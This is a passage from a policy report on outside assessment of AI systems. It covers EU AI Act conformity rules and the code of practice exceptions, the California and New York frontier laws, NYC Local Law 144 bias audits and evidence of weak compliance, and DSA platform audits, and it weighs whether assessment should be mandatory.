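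For nearly all Annex III uses, the provider does the assessment itself. These uses include hiring and credit scoring, so the lender's loan model and the retailer's hiring screen would both be high-risk. The Act would not require an outsider to examine either system. Nor would it require a review by an employee from outside the development team, which MEASURE 1.3 calls for.

Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. A provider can choose to assess its own biometric system only if it has fully applied harmonised standards, technical standards that European bodies write at the European Commission's request. Otherwise it must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. If police or immigration authorities will use the system, a public regulator does the assessment instead of the notified body.

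For products, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own safety law. Some of these laws require a notified body, and others let manufacturers certify their own products if they follow harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, makes clear that a manufacturer doesn't lose this option by adding a high-risk AI component. But the manufacturer must also have applied standards or official specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

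The shortage of standards pushes some providers towards outside assessment. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If the rest are late again, providers of biometric systems will have to use a notified body until the standards are published.

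The Act sets fairly strict independence rules for notified bodies. A notified body must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The AEF-1 standard, by contrast, lets a competitor own an assessor if the assessor discloses the ownership. The notified body's managers and assessors can't help design, develop or market high-risk AI systems, or sell consultancy that might conflict with their judgement. When it reviews a biometric system, the notified body can examine the training data and, if other checks aren't enough, the model itself. However, the provider can usually choose any notified body, the same arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat.

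None of these duties applies yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 as the start date for products. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A system already on the market when its duties begin can stay there without an assessment until its design changes significantly. A vendor that first sells a hiring screen in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same version for years.

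Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly delay its requirements. The delay was still reasonable if the alternative was enforcing an assessment duty without standards or enough approved assessors. But nobody will have evidence on how well the Act's assessments work until 2028 at the earliest as a result.

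### The EU code of practice and its two exceptions

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for systemic risks, meaning risks that could harm the public on a large scale, but the Act doesn't require them to use outside assessors. The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025, and developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to have qualified outside assessors test each of these models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests.

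The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. Roughly, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant capability tests, and the developer must know of no difference that would make it more dangerous. This is sensible for a small update, since assessors are scarce and testing the same abilities again would waste their time. But the developer makes the comparison, so whether outsiders test the model depends on the results of the developer's own tests.

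The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified assessor. It must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Without this exception, a shortage of assessors could block a release that raises no safety concerns. But the developer writes the call, and if it offers a low fee, two weeks of access and a harsh confidentiality agreement, it may get no applicants and can then say that it tried. The Commission could prevent this by asking to see the terms.

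Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the 26 companies on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant to this report. Meta refused to sign, and the list included no Chinese developer. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but they can argue that they have done so without outside assessors.

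Signing a code doesn't guarantee that a company is following the law either. The European Union describes the codes as having "limited legal effect", and they do not create a presumption that a company complies. Only harmonised standards can do that, and the European Parliament notes that the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. This power may matter more than the code, because the developer would not choose the experts.

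### Two state laws that require disclosure

California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much outside assessors were involved, but a developer that used none could say so and still comply.

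Such disclosure is still better than none. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company that invents an outside review risks a fine. Customers and journalists can also compare developers' disclosures. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the bill.

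New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so it also relies on disclosure. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. The law does not require developers to give outside assessors access, though a well-staffed office might learn a lot from the incident reports.

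### Licensed private verifiers

Fathom's proposal for licensed private assessors falls between a mandate and a voluntary scheme. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill based on this idea, would have let the state license private organisations to certify AI developers and their models. Certification would have been optional, but it would have helped a developer defend itself against some lawsuits over injuries. The bill did not pass that year.

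Protection from lawsuits is a strong incentive, and it would cost the state very little. But liability is one of the main reasons a company would pay for a review voluntarily, and the protection could weaken that reason. If a certificate reduces a developer's expected share of a $100 million loss from $40 million to $10 million, the developer has good reason to get the certificate but less reason to care whether the review was thorough. The scheme would work only if the state took licences away from lenient verifiers, because developers would otherwise look for the easiest one.

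### The White House Accord and Amodei's plan

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

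1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal and external auditors.

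The accord resembles the three lines model with an outside assessor added. It goes further than MEASURE 1.3 in one respect, because internal experts can't replace the outside assessor. The fourth layer is also useful, since an assessor who reports to directors doesn't have to persuade the executives who want to launch. But the accord is two pages long and creates no new legal requirements, so a company that narrowed its assessor's access next year would face embarrassment at most. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

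The accord allows that its measures may eventually become law. Dario Amodei's plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), would put much of this into legislation for frontier developers. The plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded assessors. The government could block a risky training run, and developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

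David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December 2026, meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests, often by making it expensive for rivals to compete. The worry is plausible, because a compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 0.2% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion but 20% for one earning $100 million. Anthropic would also have less to change than its rivals, because it already has METR inside the company.

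A high threshold would answer much of this objection. If the law covered only developers above a revenue or computing limit, as the main duties in SB 53 do, a small rival would pay nothing until it grew. The power to block training would also bind Anthropic, which would be an odd request if the company expected to control the regulator. Sacks's worry seems more serious when applied to the law's details. If the largest developers got to choose the assessors or write the tests, they could make a strict law easy to satisfy, whatever Amodei intended. Those details would matter even if he had never proposed the plan.

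### How Local Law 144 defines an independent auditor

New York City has the longest record of requiring outside audits of AI. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotion. Employers can use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

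The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) says who counts as independent. The auditor must be capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit. An auditor does not qualify if they:

- are or were involved in using, developing or distributing the tool;
- work for the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit; or
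- have a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

This excludes a statistician from another department of the employer, whom MEASURE 1.3 would accept. But the last two conditions apply only during the audit, so an engineer who worked on a different product could leave the vendor on Friday and start auditing the hiring tool on Monday. The rule also lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, and it doesn't mention offers of future work.

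The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. In an example from the rule, a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio for women is 0.47 / 0.48, or about 0.98. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb from federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and deserves investigation.

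The auditor can leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the same example, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7 out of 17, and the auditor wouldn't have to report it. This exception makes statistical sense, because one more selection would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 0.90. But it also means that a small group could go unexamined every year, even if the tool always treated it badly.

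Two other gaps matter more. Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to reach any particular ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using it. The calculation also doesn't show whether the tool picks good employees, since software that chose applicants by lottery would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

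### The study of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list based mainly on companies that hire Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers checked all the students' findings and asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

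| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to candidates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. An article by the human resources association SHRM quotes the journalist Hilke Schellmann calling the law "absolutely toothless".

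The figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law, because some may not have used a hiring tool and others may have sent their notices by email, which the students couldn't see. The sample also favours employers that hire graduates, and the students searched only a few months after enforcement began. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have had one.

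### How employers' discretion weakened the law

The uncertainty comes from how the rule defines a hiring tool. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. The retailer would need an audit if it gave its screening score a weight of 40%, and the CV and a questionnaire 30% each. It wouldn't need one if it changed the weights to 33% for the score, 33% for the CV and 34% for the questionnaire, and never used the score to overrule a recruiter, even though the software and any bias in it would be the same.

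The employer makes this judgement itself, and nobody outside the company can see the weights. The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. Some or all of those 23 may have been right. One company that used such tools said it had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which the researchers count as a possible benefit of the law. But it is unclear whether the applicants were better off with human recruiters, who don't have to be audited for bias.

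Discretion may also have distorted the results that employers did publish. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If, hypothetically, 50 of 100 audited tools have a low ratio, and employers publish 20 of the good audits and one of the bad ones, readers will see 95% of tools passing when the true figure is 50%.

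Employers have good reason to hide a bad result. Posting a ratio of 0.6 gives a rejected applicant evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, while not posting it risks a city fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, or about $547,500 a year for a single violation. The employer's lawyers may well see the fine as the smaller risk, especially if nobody is likely to impose it. Even an honest auditor can't do much if the client can withhold the report.

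Wright and colleagues recommend basing the law's scope on what a tool does, such as scoring or ranking applicants, instead of on how much weight an employer says it gives the score. They also recommend a single public repository for audits in a common format. A law could also protect employers from being sued over audits they publish. Employers would probably then publish more bad results, but people harmed by the tools would lose evidence they could use in court. Protecting an employer only for a few months while it fixes the problem might be a fair compromise.

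The AI Act contains a similar risk, because a provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. But the provider must write down its reasons before it sells the system and register the system in an EU database. Regulators can ask to see those reasons, whereas New York City had no such record to inspect.

### What the State Comptroller found

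In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller's auditors interviewed officials, examined records and made test calls to 311, the city's information and complaints line. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

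The state's auditors then repeated the city department's review of 32 companies that had published audits. The department had found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the data, the public posting and the independence of the companies' auditors. Earlier researchers had identified these companies because they had posted something, so employers that posted nothing may well have done worse. The 17 are only potential violations, and nobody has tested them in court.

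This was in effect a second check of the regulator's work, and it shows why a regulator needs to do more than read what companies publish. The department had not followed its own procedures for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. It relied mostly on complaints, but an applicant who never learns that software rejected her won't complain about it. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller's office concluded that the department did have this power but rarely used it.

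The department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It agreed to track complaints properly, monitor whether audits were up to date and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to look for violations that nobody had complained about, or to fully investigate those the Comptroller had found. DLA Piper and the consultancy where Timko and Schmidt work both sell compliance services and expect stricter enforcement. If nobody searches for employers that post nothing, stricter enforcement might mainly affect the minority that already publish their audits.

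### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) avoids some of these problems. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission decides which services qualify, so a company can't declare itself exempt. The audit covers almost all of the company's duties under the Act, including its assessment of the risks it poses to society. The company must respond to any recommendations and publish the audit report, though it can remove confidential information.

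The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit. But the platform picks the auditor and can keep the same one for ten years in a row. Gujarat's factories had to change auditors after three years, and their auditors still filed false reports.

The first audit reports appeared in late 2024, and there is little evidence on whether they have changed anything. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) notes that algorithm auditors often struggle to get the data they need, and disagree about which fairness measures to use. Either problem could prevent a platform's auditor from judging whether a risk assessment is right, even if the auditor can check that it exists.

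The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, doesn't show that the audits work. The fine concerned misleading "verified" badges, the platform's record of its advertising and researchers' access to data. The Commission had opened the investigation two years earlier, before any platform had published an audit. It gathered its evidence using its own legal powers, and journalists and academics had already drawn attention to some of the same problems. The audits may still have helped by making platforms document how their systems work and fix faults before the auditors arrive, but nobody has compared similar platforms with and without them.

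Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission will soon use a company's DSA risk assessments and audits as its starting point for assessing an AI system the company builds into one of these platforms. A weak audit could therefore make two laws less effective.

### Should outside assessment be mandatory?

The best argument for a mandate is that the companies with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. METR's four-company assessment in early 2026 covered only companies that had agreed to it, and Meta refused to sign the EU code. A voluntary scheme also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for the assessment and risk bad publicity while a rival that opts out does neither. A law removes that disadvantage by requiring both to be assessed.

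Voluntary assessments, however, have gone deeper than any mandatory one described here. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's assessors are examining its training runs. New York's auditors, by contrast, calculate ratios from a spreadsheet, often without direct access to the vendor's model. Companies may also be more candid with assessors they invited than with inspectors whose report could lead to a fine. But bank examiners get candid answers under a legal mandate, partly because banks know the examiners will return and can check those answers.

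#### Too few assessors

A mandate creates demand for assessors much faster than anyone can train them. Suppose 20 qualified teams can each do three thorough assessments a year, or 60 in total, and a new law requires 300. Either unqualified teams do the other 240, or the qualified ones spend a fifth as long on each. In both cases, readers of the 300 reports might not be able to tell which were any good. The price of a proper assessment would also rise, possibly beyond what universities and charities can pay for their own work.

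The EU has run into this problem twice. It gave "delayed establishment" of its assessment system as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties, and its code excuses developers who can't find an assessor. It is also letting existing notified bodies for products, such as those that certify medical devices, assess AI systems before being approved under the AI Act. Authorities must already have checked the bodies' independence and competence under the product law, and the bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. This is a practical way to find more assessors, though a body that specializes in medical devices may have little experience of machine learning.

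A mandate could also reduce the shortage of auditors in the long run. Few people will train for a job that depends on invitations from six companies, and a legal requirement would offer steadier work. New York's law created a small market for auditors, but *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, too few to support many firms.

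#### Box-ticking

The other danger is that assessors will check only what the law specifies. Local Law 144 specifies a calculation, so employers buy that calculation. They have little reason to pay extra for an auditor to check whether the tool can tell a good employee from a bad one, or to test it on applicants with disabilities, whom the required ratios don't cover. The employer can then describe its tool as independently audited, and many applicants will assume the audit covered much more than it did.

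A law that only asks for "a thorough independent assessment" is hard to enforce against a lenient assessor, because a court would struggle to say whether a report met it. But the methods for testing frontier models are still unsettled, so a law that specified today's tests would probably be out of date within a year. It would be safer for the law to set the conditions of the assessment, such as who appoints the assessor, what the assessor can see and who reads the result, and to let a regulator update the tests.

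#### What would make a mandate work better

The best evidence on this question comes from the Gujarat experiment, although audits there were mandatory throughout. The legal duty alone did not produce honest reports, but false reports became much rarer once factories no longer chose and paid their auditors and someone checked the auditors' work. New York's law requires audits without those safeguards, so its disappointing record is a reason to doubt that design, but much weaker evidence about what a better law could achieve.

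A lawmaker who wanted to avoid New York's problems would first stop companies from deciding who is covered. The regulator should appoint the assessor or draw one from an approved list, and the assessor should report directly to the regulator so that the client can't hide a bad result. The regulator also needs money to repeat a sample of the assessments, as PCAOB inspectors do for financial audits. These changes would cost much more than a complaints hotline, and a city that can't afford them may do better to require only a public register of hiring tools, which researchers could investigate.

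The shortage of assessors is a good reason to start with very few companies. Six companies signed the White House Accord, and two deep assessments a year at each would make 12, which the existing organisations could probably manage with more staff. The arguments for a mandate are also strongest for these companies, because an accident with a frontier model could harm people worldwide who have no contract with the developer. Extending the same duty to every hiring tool in Europe would require thousands of assessments, and for some years most would probably be little better than New York's.
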